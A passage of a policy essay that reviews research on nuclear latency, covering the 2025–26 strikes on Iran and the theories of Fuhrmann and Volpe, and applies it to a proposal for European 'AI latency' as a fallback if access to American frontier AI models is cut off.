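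The IAEA had to judge the damage from satellite images. It concluded that the attacks had destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz, extensively damaged the underground halls there and very significantly damaged Fordow. The three plants had held more than 20,000 centrifuges before the war. The attackers also hit the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, including the metal-production area, and workshops that made centrifuge parts in Karaj, Tehran and Isfahan.

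Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said about two years. The estimates depend largely on what happened to the uranium. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in tunnels at Isfahan, which seem to have escaped destruction. According to a February 2026 report carried by ThePrint, the IAEA and Western powers believed that most of the 60 per cent stock was intact.

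The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and in July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) confirmed that inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station. They could not say where the enriched uranium was, how much remained or whether Iran was still enriching.

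The strikes therefore made Iran's breakout time longer, but also much harder to estimate. Estimating it requires knowing the size of the uranium stock and the number of working centrifuges, and outsiders now know neither. Iran could move less than half a tonne of uranium in a few vehicles. If it had hidden a few hundred advanced centrifuges and could assemble and power them unnoticed, the two-week figure for Fordow would apply again.

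### War and deadlock in 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the first strikes killed Khamenei. The IAEA later saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

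A ceasefire in April ended the heaviest fighting. In June the two governments agreed a memorandum. It required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The agreement soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States is blockading Iranian ports, and tankers have hit mines in the strait. On 1 December Qatar said it was still trying to restart talks, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

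The dispute over inspections has hardened too. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the agency still could not account for the uranium enriched to 60 per cent or for 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency also did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant that Iran had announced the day before the first strikes, or whether it held any nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

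Iran argues that it has no duty to accept full inspection while under threat of attack. Its security chief has also ruled out sending the uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has seen no sign that Iran is repairing the bombed plants. Attention has moved to Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that American forces have not attacked. In late November Trump said American forces would "absolutely" hit it if strikes resumed, but added that the United States had seen no real activity there (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

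### Why Iran was attacked, and what others might learn

One lesson is that Iran got too close to a bomb. Volpe argues that a state in that position struggles to convince others that it will stop. Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran's plants while the 2015 limits held. They did so only after the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb had fallen from a year to days. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which has almost no civilian use, made its intentions look worse. On this view, Iran could have kept Natanz and its expertise, and avoided attack, by enriching to no more than 5 per cent under inspection.

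But Israel may have attacked when it did because an attack had become much less dangerous. In the autumn of 2024 it had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and damaged Iran's air defences. Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when neither country was nearly as close to a bomb as Iran was. Staying further from the threshold might therefore have delayed an attack on Iran without preventing it.

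Others conclude that Iran stopped too soon. North Korea tested a weapon in 2006, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites. But Iran would have had to survive the period between deciding to build a weapon and having one it could use. Israel stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and knew where to find its leading scientists in June 2025, so Israel might well have detected a final push to build a weapon and attacked sooner. North Korea was also protected before it had a bomb because its artillery could hit Seoul, and Iran had no such protection.

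The comparison with Japan suggests that Iran was attacked more for its hostility and secrecy than for its centrifuges. Japan has enough fissile material at home for about a hundred times as many bombs as Iran had, though in a less convenient form, and no government has threatened to bomb its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Japan is an American ally that publishes its holdings. Iran's leaders have called for the end of Israel and armed its enemies. Days before the strikes, IAEA (2025) concluded that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three locations. Two months before the strikes, Fuhrmann wrote that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence but was at a disadvantage because some American and Israeli officials believed it was set on building a bomb.

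Hostility probably did more than secrecy to provoke the attack on Iran. Brazil hid an enrichment plant and drilled a shaft for nuclear tests, but Argentina responded with visits rather than an attack. However, Brazil was much further from a bomb, so Iran's closeness to one may also have contributed.

It is also possible that Israel and the United States would have attacked Iran whatever it did with its uranium. The 2026 war supports this view more than the 2025 war does. Some months after the first strikes, Grossi said Iran did not appear to be enriching, according to Kurdistan24's *'Urgently Needs to be Addressed'*. The United States attacked anyway, two days after a round of talks, and the opening strikes killed Iran's leader. By then, American aims seem to have gone beyond stopping enrichment. In June 2025, American forces struck only three sites, all of them nuclear, before Trump pushed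 for a ceasefire. That choice of targets is hard to explain without the nuclear programme.

The most convincing explanation combines Israel's hostility to Iran with Iran's closeness to a bomb. Hostility made Israel willing to attack, and the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent gave it an urgent reason and made it easier to bring in the United States. Historians could test this with Israeli records that show whether planners chose the date because of the stock or because Iran's defences were weak. Records of the 2025 talks would show whether Washington would have settled for low enrichment under inspection. In public it demanded that Iran give up enrichment altogether, and if that was its final position, Iran could not have made itself safe by enriching less.

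Evidence from inside Iran would help to judge whether it stopped too soon. If Khamenei never intended to build a bomb, the plants alone failed to deter an attack. If engineers were secretly working on a warhead in 2025, as Netanyahu claimed, Iran was attacked during a weapons programme, and its case is weaker evidence about states that really do stop. If Iran dilutes its remaining uranium under inspection and the attacks continue, it will be much harder to dismiss the view that restraint would not have protected it.

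## When latency has deterred attack, won concessions or provoked force

Israel and the United States bombed Iran, but nobody has attacked Japan, which has far more fissile material. This comparison cannot show how much nuclear latency contributed to either outcome, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Political scientists have therefore studied many latent states over several decades, but they disagree about whether latency deters attack, wins concessions or provokes force.

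### Deterrence without a weapon

A government deters an opponent by convincing it that some action would fail or bring too much harm in return. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of Matthew Fuhrmann's 2024 book, the government must be able to inflict that harm, and the opponent must think there is some chance that it would. The opponent must also believe that it will avoid the harm by holding back. States with nuclear arsenals rarely have trouble with this last condition, since few people expect an unprovoked nuclear attack. A state that may be about to build its first bomb has more trouble, because its rivals may expect it to build one whatever they do.

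Fuhrmann describes three ways a state could use its ability to build nuclear weapons without building them. In one, "deterrence by proliferation", the state threatens to build them if another state crosses some line, which would leave that other state facing a new nuclear power. In March 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm itself if anyone attacked it, so the decision depended least of all on Yugoslavia. The country had a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had made a similar threat in 1961, when he promised to obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Most observers believe that Israel had assembled a bomb by 1967, but Egypt never built one.

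In "deterrence by delayed attack", the state threatens to build a bomb after a war begins and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could make a crude device within a year, so China or North Korea might be cautious in a crisis with it. But the delay is a serious weakness. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and a state that fell that quickly would not have time to build a bomb.

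"Deterrence by doubt" depends on an opponent being unsure whether a state already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in February 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops. Saddam Hussein had ordered a crash programme after invading Kuwait and hoped to have a weapon by April. The American-led coalition attacked anyway and freed Kuwait within days.

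All three threats depend on how much other governments fear another nuclear-armed state. A country behind the AI frontier could expect the same effect from threatening to build its own model only if its rivals feared that model similarly.

### What makes the threat believable

Delay weakens these threats. An opponent may not think far enough ahead to consider a bomb that does not exist yet, or may expect to prevent it with sanctions, aid or air strikes. Its leaders may also care little about harm that will fall on their successors. Carrying out the threat would hurt the latent state too, since it would face sanctions and could hardly repeat the threat once it had armed. The threat is therefore believable only when the stakes are high. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, for example, nobody had reason to expect Japan to build a bomb in response.

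Enrichment and reprocessing plants help because they shorten the time a state would need to build a bomb. They are also better evidence of a government's seriousness than speeches, since they cost money and often cause trouble with the United States. But they only have these effects if other governments know about them. Before its first nuclear test, North Korea showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium metal and told them that they had now seen its deterrent.

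The plants also have to be active. Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb first, because it had run a reprocessing plant from 1966 to 1974. Yet he finds that other governments worried about Argentina's continuing work, and no sign that they worried about a Belgian bomb by then. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, the staff of the US National Security Council predicted that a humiliating defeat would virtually guarantee an Argentine nuclear weapons capability. Britain retook the islands anyway, and Argentina did not build a weapon.

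Fuhrmann's other condition is restraint, which means that the government keeps the option of a bomb but is not racing to build one. A government can show restraint by joining and obeying the NPT, and by avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. Restraint makes an attack seem less urgent. It is also essential to deterrence by proliferation, because an opponent that expects the bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back. However, a state that convinces everyone it has no bomb can no longer benefit from doubt about whether it has one.

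It is unclear whether outsiders believe such signals. A statistical test of three costly signals of peaceful intent found that none affected how often nuclear-capable states became targets in military disputes. Nuclear-capable states whose leaders were former rebels were significantly more likely to become targets. That fits the Iranian case, in which Israel's view of the government probably mattered more than any particular assurance.

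### Fuhrmann's statistical findings

Fuhrmann built a database of enrichment and reprocessing facilities with research assistants and nuclear engineers from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Texas A&M University. It covers about 250 sites in 33 countries, from laboratory experiments to commercial plants, and replaces the earlier dataset, which counted 31.

In one of his main tests, he measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, a standard measure of whether governments want the same things. He then looked at how that similarity changed after one rival gained the ability to enrich or reprocess. He classified each programme by whether the government was racing for a bomb or only keeping the option open.

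Votes might have converged for other reasons, so he used difference-in-differences to compare the change in these pairs with the change in similar pairs in which neither state had gained the technology. As an invented example, suppose two rivals agree on 50 per cent of votes before one of them opens an enrichment plant and 56 per cent afterwards. If agreement in comparable pairs without a new plant rose from 50 to 51 per cent over the same years, the plant's estimated effect is five percentage points.

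After a state with a restrained programme gained the technology, its foreign policy alignment with its rival improved by 8 to 12 per cent, and the improvement lasted at least six years. When the state was racing for a bomb, alignment worsened by 10 to 32 per cent. These opposite results support Fuhrmann's view that a study which groups all latent states together will miss important differences between them.

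These percentages describe voting, and a rival that votes more like Japan at the UN might still attack it. *Reaping Rewards*, the statistical chapter of Fuhrmann's book (2024), also analyzes fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. In his talks and articles, Fuhrmann reports that restrained latent states had fewer crises, that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons, and that American allies among them eventually hosted more American troops. His post on the Page 99 Test blog (2024) lists much the same benefits and warns that the strategy can invite military conflict. Latent states that raced for a bomb had less reliable protection from conflict and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

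He also examined what leaders believed in ten cases. A secret Brazilian National Security Council document from 1978 claimed that nuclear latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. In 1987 the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that Spanish officials considered their nuclear capacity a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa. These sources are good evidence of why governments wanted the technology but weak evidence that it worked, because officials who had spent public money on nuclear plants had reason to think well of them, and the North African governments may never have considered a Spanish bomb.

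In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, published by War on the Rocks in August 2026, Fuhrmann (2026) revisits an article he wrote the year before. He keeps its three conditions for success: the means to make fissile material, reassurance that the state is not bent on arming, and high stakes. He also still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan best placed to meet them. He thinks few foreign observers suspect any of the three of running a secret bomb programme, so their assurances are believable.

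That choice of countries makes the theory harder to test. All three are allies under the American nuclear umbrella, which would explain an absence of attacks at least as well as their enrichment plants do. Iran was the latent state that most needed its capacity to deter an attack, but it was attacked anyway. This is consistent with Fuhrmann's theory, since some American and Israeli officials thought Iran was determined to build a bomb, but it means the theory predicts the least protection for the states in most danger.

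### Volpe's trade-off between threat and assurance

Some governments have wanted more than protection from their nuclear programmes. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) examines when a state can use the prospect of a bomb to win concessions from the United States, such as money, troops or territory. Political scientists call this compellence, as opposed to deterrence, which aims to keep things as they are.

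Volpe argues that a state seeking concessions must convince Washington that it would build a bomb if refused and that it would not build one if Washington agreed. A state with little nuclear technology can credibly promise to stop, but its threat is weak. As its capability grows, the threat becomes more believable, while the promise becomes harder to believe and harder to prove. Leverage should therefore be greatest at a middle level of capability.

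A deal is worth more to Washington the more it reduces the chance that a state builds a bomb. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state doing only laboratory research has a 10 per cent chance of building one if Washington refuses its demands and a 5 per cent chance if Washington grants them. A concession then reduces the risk by 5 percentage points. Once the state has a working enrichment plant under inspection, the figures might be 60 and 10 per cent, and a concession reduces the risk by 50 points. If the state goes on to produce weapon-grade uranium and work on a warhead, they might be 95 and 75 per cent. The threat is then at its most frightening, but a concession reduces the risk by only 20 points, because Washington expects a bomb anyway.

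To test the argument, Volpe first used the theory to predict when a state should be best placed to bargain. He then examined the nuclear programmes of American allies and adversaries over six decades to find where the middle range lies in practice, and placed it around the ability to produce fissile material. Finally, he studied attempts by South Korea, Japan and North Korea to win concessions, and concluded that this range gave the best results for all three countries.

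South Korea tried to acquire a plutonium capability in the early 1970s to keep American troops from leaving. Japan threatened to keep its civilian nuclear programme free of restrictions while pressing for the return of Okinawa. In the early 1990s North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless the United States provided energy aid. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange new reactors and fuel oil in return for a freeze on North Korean plutonium production.

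These cases are useful because the states had very different relations with Washington, but there are only three, and most of the concessions had several causes. For example, the United States wanted to keep its bases and its alliance with Japan, and might have returned Okinawa without any nuclear threat. Libya is also hard to interpret. In 2003 it gave up its centrifuges in exchange for sanctions relief, although it was still far from producing material for a bomb. Volpe groups Libya with states that turned to diplomacy under pressure, and in such cases the size of the concession may reflect fear of attack as much as the value of the programme.

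Fuhrmann and Volpe agree that assurance matters, but Fuhrmann predicts that a restrained state generally gains influence as it gets closer to a bomb, while Volpe predicts that getting closer reduces influence beyond a certain point. Iran's experience supports Volpe's prediction. It won relief from sanctions in 2015, when it was months from having enough material for a bomb, and was attacked in 2025, when it was days away.

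Japan is well past the middle range in fissile material, and Washington still believes its promises. Japan made those promises over decades, through the NPT, inspection and an alliance it would lose by breaking them. A trusted ally can therefore probably build much more capability than an adversary before its assurances fail and further gains reduce its leverage. This would explain why both theories have cases in their favour.

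### Studies that find no deterrent effect

Sceptics of latent deterrence once argued mainly about disarmament. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads and keep only the ability to rebuild them, so that every government would know that aggression could still end in nuclear war. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz replied that such a world would be unstable, because in a crisis each state would rush to rearm for fear that a rival would do so first. Neither side had much evidence, because nobody had tried the arrangement.

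In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark compared latent states with others on a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between latency and how often a state became the target of a violent dispute. Latent states were no more successful at winning concessions, and they were more likely to face American sanctions.

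After the 2015 nuclear agreement, they expected latency to do more harm than good to Iran's economy and security. The 2025 war supports this view, although Iran was by then enriching uranium far beyond the agreement's limits, and its conflict with Israel had other causes.

Other results conflict with theirs. In 2015 Fuhrmann and Tkach had found that latent states were less likely to become targets. Later studies using the same dataset disagree. One, which analyzes every pair of states in every year from 1945 to 2000, finds that latency reduces the chance of being targeted. Another, which analyzes single countries from 1939 to 2004, finds no significant effect. Because the finding changes with the choice of unit of analysis and control variables, a government should not stake its security on it.

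Both analyses found that latent states started more disputes. In the study of pairs of states, the chance that a state would start a dispute with a particular other state in a given year was about 0.021 per cent if it was latent and 0.015 per cent if it was not, an increase of about 40 per cent from a very low level. Leaders who believe that their nuclear option protects them may take more risks. If so, a latent state could be attacked less often and still end up in as many conflicts.

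Fuhrmann argues that the results are mixed because latency helps restrained states and harms those racing for a bomb, and averaging the two groups hides this difference. This explanation is reasonable, and his voting results support it. But researchers have to judge which governments were racing, often from the same documents and events that show how their rivals treated them. If a state's rivals are hostile, its officials are more likely to talk about needing a bomb, and historians are more likely to classify its programme as a race.

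### The problem of who chooses latency

A raw comparison between latent states and all others would be misleading, because the alliances, rivalries and economic capacity that help predict which states acquire these plants also affect how likely a state is to be attacked.

The error can go in either direction. A state with dangerous neighbours may build an enrichment plant because it expects a war. If the war comes, a careless comparison would attribute it to the plant. The Netherlands has a commercial enrichment industry, but it is also rich and belongs to NATO, and it would be safe without centrifuges. The same comparison would attribute some of its safety to them.

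Fuhrmann's method removes differences between countries that stay the same over time, such as geography. It is less able to account for changes that happen at about the same time as a state becomes latent. Argentina's relations with Brazil, for example, improved after it announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium. But the two countries had already settled their dispute over the Itaipu dam, and both soon replaced military governments with civilian ones. A calculation that starts in 1983 could therefore attribute to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu an improvement that had begun without it.

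American troop deployments are similarly hard to interpret. Fuhrmann finds that allies hosted more American troops some time after they became latent, which could mean that Washington was trying to persuade them not to build a bomb. It could also mean that a growing outside threat led both the ally to invest in nuclear technology and the United States to send soldiers. Matching each ally with a similar one reduces this problem only if the researcher can measure how threatened each government felt.

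Better evidence would come from states that gained or lost the technology for reasons unrelated to their security, such as a supplier going bankrupt. Suppliers' decisions are seldom unrelated to security. Washington let Japan open the Tokai plant partly because it valued the alliance, and it blocked South Korea from buying a French plant partly because it suspected a weapons programme. There are also few countries to study, and serious attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, so a few cases can strongly affect the result.

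Case studies avoid some of these difficulties because historians can ask what a particular government feared when it made a decision. A cabinet record showing that leaders called off an attack because the target might build a bomb would be better evidence of such fears than any correlation. But much of the published evidence concerns what the latent state hoped its rivals would think.

### What predicts a preventive strike

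A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps identified eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another state's nuclear plants. Governments consider such attacks more often than they carry them out, so a latent state may face a risk of attack that never becomes public.

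Latency deters an attacker that thinks an attack would make a bomb more likely, but if the attacker thinks bombing the plants would make a bomb less likely, the programme becomes a reason to attack. That judgement depends on whether the attacker expects the state to build a bomb anyway and whether it thinks it can destroy the programme. To go ahead, it must also be willing to accept retaliation and political damage.

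Israel's June 1981 bombing of Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, met these conditions. Destroying that one site would remove most of Iraq's route to plutonium, and it would not scatter radioactive material because the reactor had not yet started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel would otherwise have had to watch Iraq make bombs of the kind dropped on Hiroshima. He had no doubt about Saddam Hussein's intentions, and Iraq's membership of the NPT did not reassure him.

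The strike destroyed the reactor, but Iraq kept its nuclear ambitions and spent much of the following decade building up its nuclear infrastructure. This allowed Saddam to order a crash programme in 1990. On the eve of the 1991 war, an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge parts in his garden.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Syria had little other nuclear industry, so Israeli officials were confident that no other site mattered. Syria could not use the reactor to deter an attack while keeping it secret, and the secrecy also left it without a peaceful explanation that others would believe.

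*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* concludes from cases like these that working enrichment or reprocessing plants make a preventive strike less attractive, because its drawbacks may outweigh what it could achieve. A state at this stage usually has several sites, some perhaps unknown to its enemies. Brazil, for example, has nine sensitive fuel-cycle facilities and six reactors spread over four states. Such a state can also move its centrifuges, as Libya did in 2002, and its scientists can rebuild what bombs destroy. Bombing reactors that have been running may release radiation.

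The strikes on Iran in June 2025 count against much of this, since Iran had working plants at several sites, one of them inside a mountain. But enrichment plants are less of a radiation hazard than reactors, and the attackers did not strike Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station, that month, which fits Fuhrmann's argument about contamination.

His argument about survival has held up better. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent seems to have survived the bombing, and the country still has people who know how to build centrifuges. Dispersal therefore limited what the attack achieved but did not prevent the attack. A government that relies on its programme being hard to destroy should expect that an enemy might attack only to delay it, as Israel did in Iraq.

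How advanced a nuclear programme is does not predict very well whether it will be attacked. Israel bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, though the Iraqi and Syrian programmes were much less advanced than Iran's. North Korea had working plutonium facilities in the 1990s, but the United States decided against a strike, with Seoul in range of North Korean artillery. Each attacked state had an enemy that assumed the worst about its intentions, had the aircraft to reach it and thought the retaliation would be bearable.

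### The cases compared

The table compares these cases with states that bargained with Washington or kept their plants without being bombed. Capability alone does not explain the different outcomes, since Japan has the most material and has never faced a strike. Openness explains more, but Iraq's reactor was under IAEA inspection when it was bombed in 1981, and Argentina and Brazil both hid enrichment plants without being attacked. An alliance with the United States seems to protect a state from force, but it also gives Washington the means to refuse it technology, as South Korea found. Argentina and Brazil had no American nuclear guarantee and were at odds with Washington over their programmes, but neither had an enemy willing to bomb it, and they could reassure each other directly.

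| Case | Capability | Visibility | Assurance | Relation to the United States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Enrichment, reprocessing technology and 44 tons of separated plutonium | Open, with full IAEA inspection | Strong: NPT, Additional Protocol, published stocks | Treaty ally | US consent to reprocessing; no attack |
| Argentina, 1983–91 | Small enrichment plant; reprocessing work | Secret until 1983, later open to Brazil | Presidential visits, then mutual inspection | At odds over its programme | Suppliers withheld technology; no attack |
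| Brazil, 1987–91 | Navy centrifuges | Secret until 1987, later open to Argentina | Presidential visits, then mutual inspection | At odds over its programme | Suppliers withheld technology; no attack |
| South Korea | Large reactor industry; no enrichment or reprocessing plant | IAEA inspection; undeclared experiments disclosed in 2004 | NPT and 1992 declaration, but public support for a bomb | Treaty ally | Gave up the French plant in 1976; still seeking fuel-cycle rights in late 2026 |
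| Saudi Arabia | No power reactors or enrichment | Limited inspection | Weak: no Additional Protocol; threat to match an Iranian bomb | Security partner | 2026 agreement that could lead to an American-run enrichment plant |
| North Korea, early 1990s | Plutonium production | Partial; dispute with IAEA inspectors | Weak | Adversary | 1994 aid agreement; nuclear test in 2006; no attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor, not yet operating | IAEA inspection | NPT member, but Israel did not believe it | Not an ally | Israel bombed the reactor; Iraq continued in secret |
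| Syria, 2007 | One reactor, not yet operating | Secret, but Israel found it | None for the hidden reactor | Adversary | Israel bombed the reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | Uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs | Regular inspection of declared plants, with gaps | Weak: undeclared past work and limits abandoned | Adversary | Israel and the United States bombed its plants and attacked again in 2026 |

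## The proposal for European AI latency

A government that wants the option of a nuclear weapon has to be able to make one, because nobody will sell it one. European governments can buy access to the best American AI models, but the supply might stop. In May 2026, Ward-Jackson and McBride suggested in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* that Europe guard against this by borrowing the idea of nuclear latency. They start from the premise that Europe must spread AI through its economy and public services or fall behind countries that do, but cannot provide the money, energy and research needed to compete at the frontier.

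Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to keep using foreign frontier models while maintaining the means to build a "good enough" replacement quickly if it loses access to them. They call this AI latency. Some Europeans want to replace American digital technology altogether, which by one estimate would cost $300 billion and take ten years. Others, such as the economist Luis Garicano, want to use the best foreign models and concentrate on applying them well, which would leave Europe with no fallback in a crisis.

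### Five elements and a coalition

The plan centres on a permanent laboratory that would adapt leading open-weight models. Its staff would practise fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples) and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to learn to do this repeatedly, but they do not expect the resulting models to match frontier models.

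Governments would also invest in shared data and in enough computing power in Europe for serious pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. They would train and retain engineers who understand every stage of model development, from preparing data to safety testing. They would commit to buying some open-source AI and would regularly change suppliers, so that ministries would already know how to replace a model in an emergency.

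The fifth element is a trigger. The participating governments would agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or a loss of access that affects critical sectors. In such a crisis, they would expand the programme and perhaps build a full-scale general-purpose model. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. They expect that without such an agreement, Europe would be paralysed when it most needs to act.

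They propose a coalition of willing countries, since getting the whole continent to agree could take too long. Each member would need a national organisation with the people and knowledge to build and adapt models. They suggest the AI company Mistral in France, the Sovereign Tech Agency in Germany, and an enlarged AI Security Institute or Incubator for AI in Britain. Mistral already trains its own large models, whereas they say the German agency's strength is maintaining software.

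The kind of event they had in mind happened a month later. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called this the arrival of the "kill switch", a threat that Europeans had discussed for months. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

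Although the episode was a sudden export restriction, it would have been a hard case for the trigger because Americans lost access too and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. The coalition would have had to decide within days whether to start training an expensive model, when the interruption might end before the training did. It could more easily have agreed to switch ministries to another supplier, which is much cheaper and easy to reverse. A workable agreement would probably need a low threshold for switching suppliers and a much higher one for building a model.

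### What the plan takes from Japan

Ward-Jackson and McBride call Japan the clearest example of latency. One lesson they draw from it is that the capacity should be useful in peacetime. Japan's nuclear fuel plants exist to serve its power stations, and Europe's engineers would adapt models for companies and public services. Samuels and Schoff see Japan's nuclear capacity as insurance against the failure of American protection, and Europe would similarly be insuring itself against the loss of American AI.

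But Japan is weaker evidence for a planned programme than the comparison implies, since its plants survived mainly because of energy policy and nuclear waste. Ward-Jackson and McBride's proposal requires governments to fund a capacity deliberately and to keep funding it through years when nothing goes wrong. They also leave out the role of the United States, which agreed to Japanese reprocessing and could suspend its consent. Europe would likewise depend on American suppliers for most of its AI chips.

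Unlike most of Japan's plutonium, Europe's AI chips are already in use by scientists and companies. In a crisis, a government would have to take the chips from these users, and Ward-Jackson and McBride do not discuss who would have the right to do this. Their plan also concentrates on computing power for training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. A European ministry that lost its American model could download an open-weight one at once, so its first need would be enough chips to run that model for all its staff.

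### Whether a weaker model could deter or extract anything

Ward-Jackson and McBride write that AI latency would provide "resilience and deterrence" but do not explain what it would deter. A European model somewhat behind the frontier would frighten neither the United States nor China, since both have better models and anyone can already download similar ones. Washington would have no reason to pay Europe to stop, as it agreed to pay North Korea in 1994.

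A European model would worry Washington only if it came close to the frontier in a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, particularly if Europe published the model. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, expects American intelligence agencies to start worrying about proliferation once a European project begins to succeed, and perhaps to press for a halt to chip exports. Europe would then gain leverage only when it also had the most to lose from being stopped. Iran had the same problem, but faced air strikes instead of export controls.

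AI latency could still deter a cut-off by making it less effective. If European hospitals, tax offices and companies could carry on with another model, an American government would gain less by threatening to withdraw American ones. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because it denies the opponent what it wants without threatening harm. The effect depends on how much worse the replacement is, which varies by use. An older model might answer taxpayers' letters quite well but be a poor defence against attackers with a newer one. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the next big advance in cyber capability is unlikely to come from the middle powers, meaning countries with considerable resources but much less influence than the United States or China.

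A fallback could also help Europe buy frontier AI on better terms. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues that a better alternative gives a middle power more leverage and weakens the pricing power of American companies. As an invented example, if a frontier model were worth €100 billion a year to Europe and the best available substitute €60 billion, Europe would pay up to €40 billion a year to keep the frontier model. If Europe's own programme raised the value of the substitute to €80 billion, Europe would pay no more than €20 billion.

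Prices offer some evidence for this. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge. They compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), with MiniMax M2.5, a widely used Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15. But Chinese developers already exert this pressure, so a European model would add leverage only where buyers trusted it more or found it better than the Chinese ones. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that buyers would trust it more for national security, where Chinese models might contain hidden behaviour that no test can reliably find.

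The leverage is therefore commercial. Leicht argues in the earlier essay *Import Imperatives* that if American companies do not offer middle powers reliable access, those countries may build their own models and buy less. Takuya Kubo made a similar argument about the American nuclear guarantee. The prospect of lost sales might win better contracts, but a president who cuts off a model for security reasons is unlikely to be thinking about lost customers.

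### What exists in late 2026

Ward-Jackson and McBride do not define "good enough", so no existing programme can clearly pass or fail their test. The programmes also have different purposes, and several are still plans.

| Programme | Resources | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public supercomputers | 24,000 AI chips in JUPITER, in Germany | Shared computing for researchers and companies | Operating; a second machine of similar class, Alice Recoque, due in France in 2027 |
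| EU AI gigafactories | Over 100,000 AI chips each; up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion private | Training and running large models | Accepting bids; first sites expected around mid-2028 |
| Mistral, France | Nvidia chips and Microsoft financing | Commercial models and hosting | Revenue below 1 per cent of Anthropic's in mid-2026 |
| SEA-LION, Singapore | State funding; Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models as a base | Adapting open-weight models | Below the frontier by design |
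| Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, South Korea | Public support for competing groups of companies | General-purpose models | Several notable models, none equal to the best American or Chinese |
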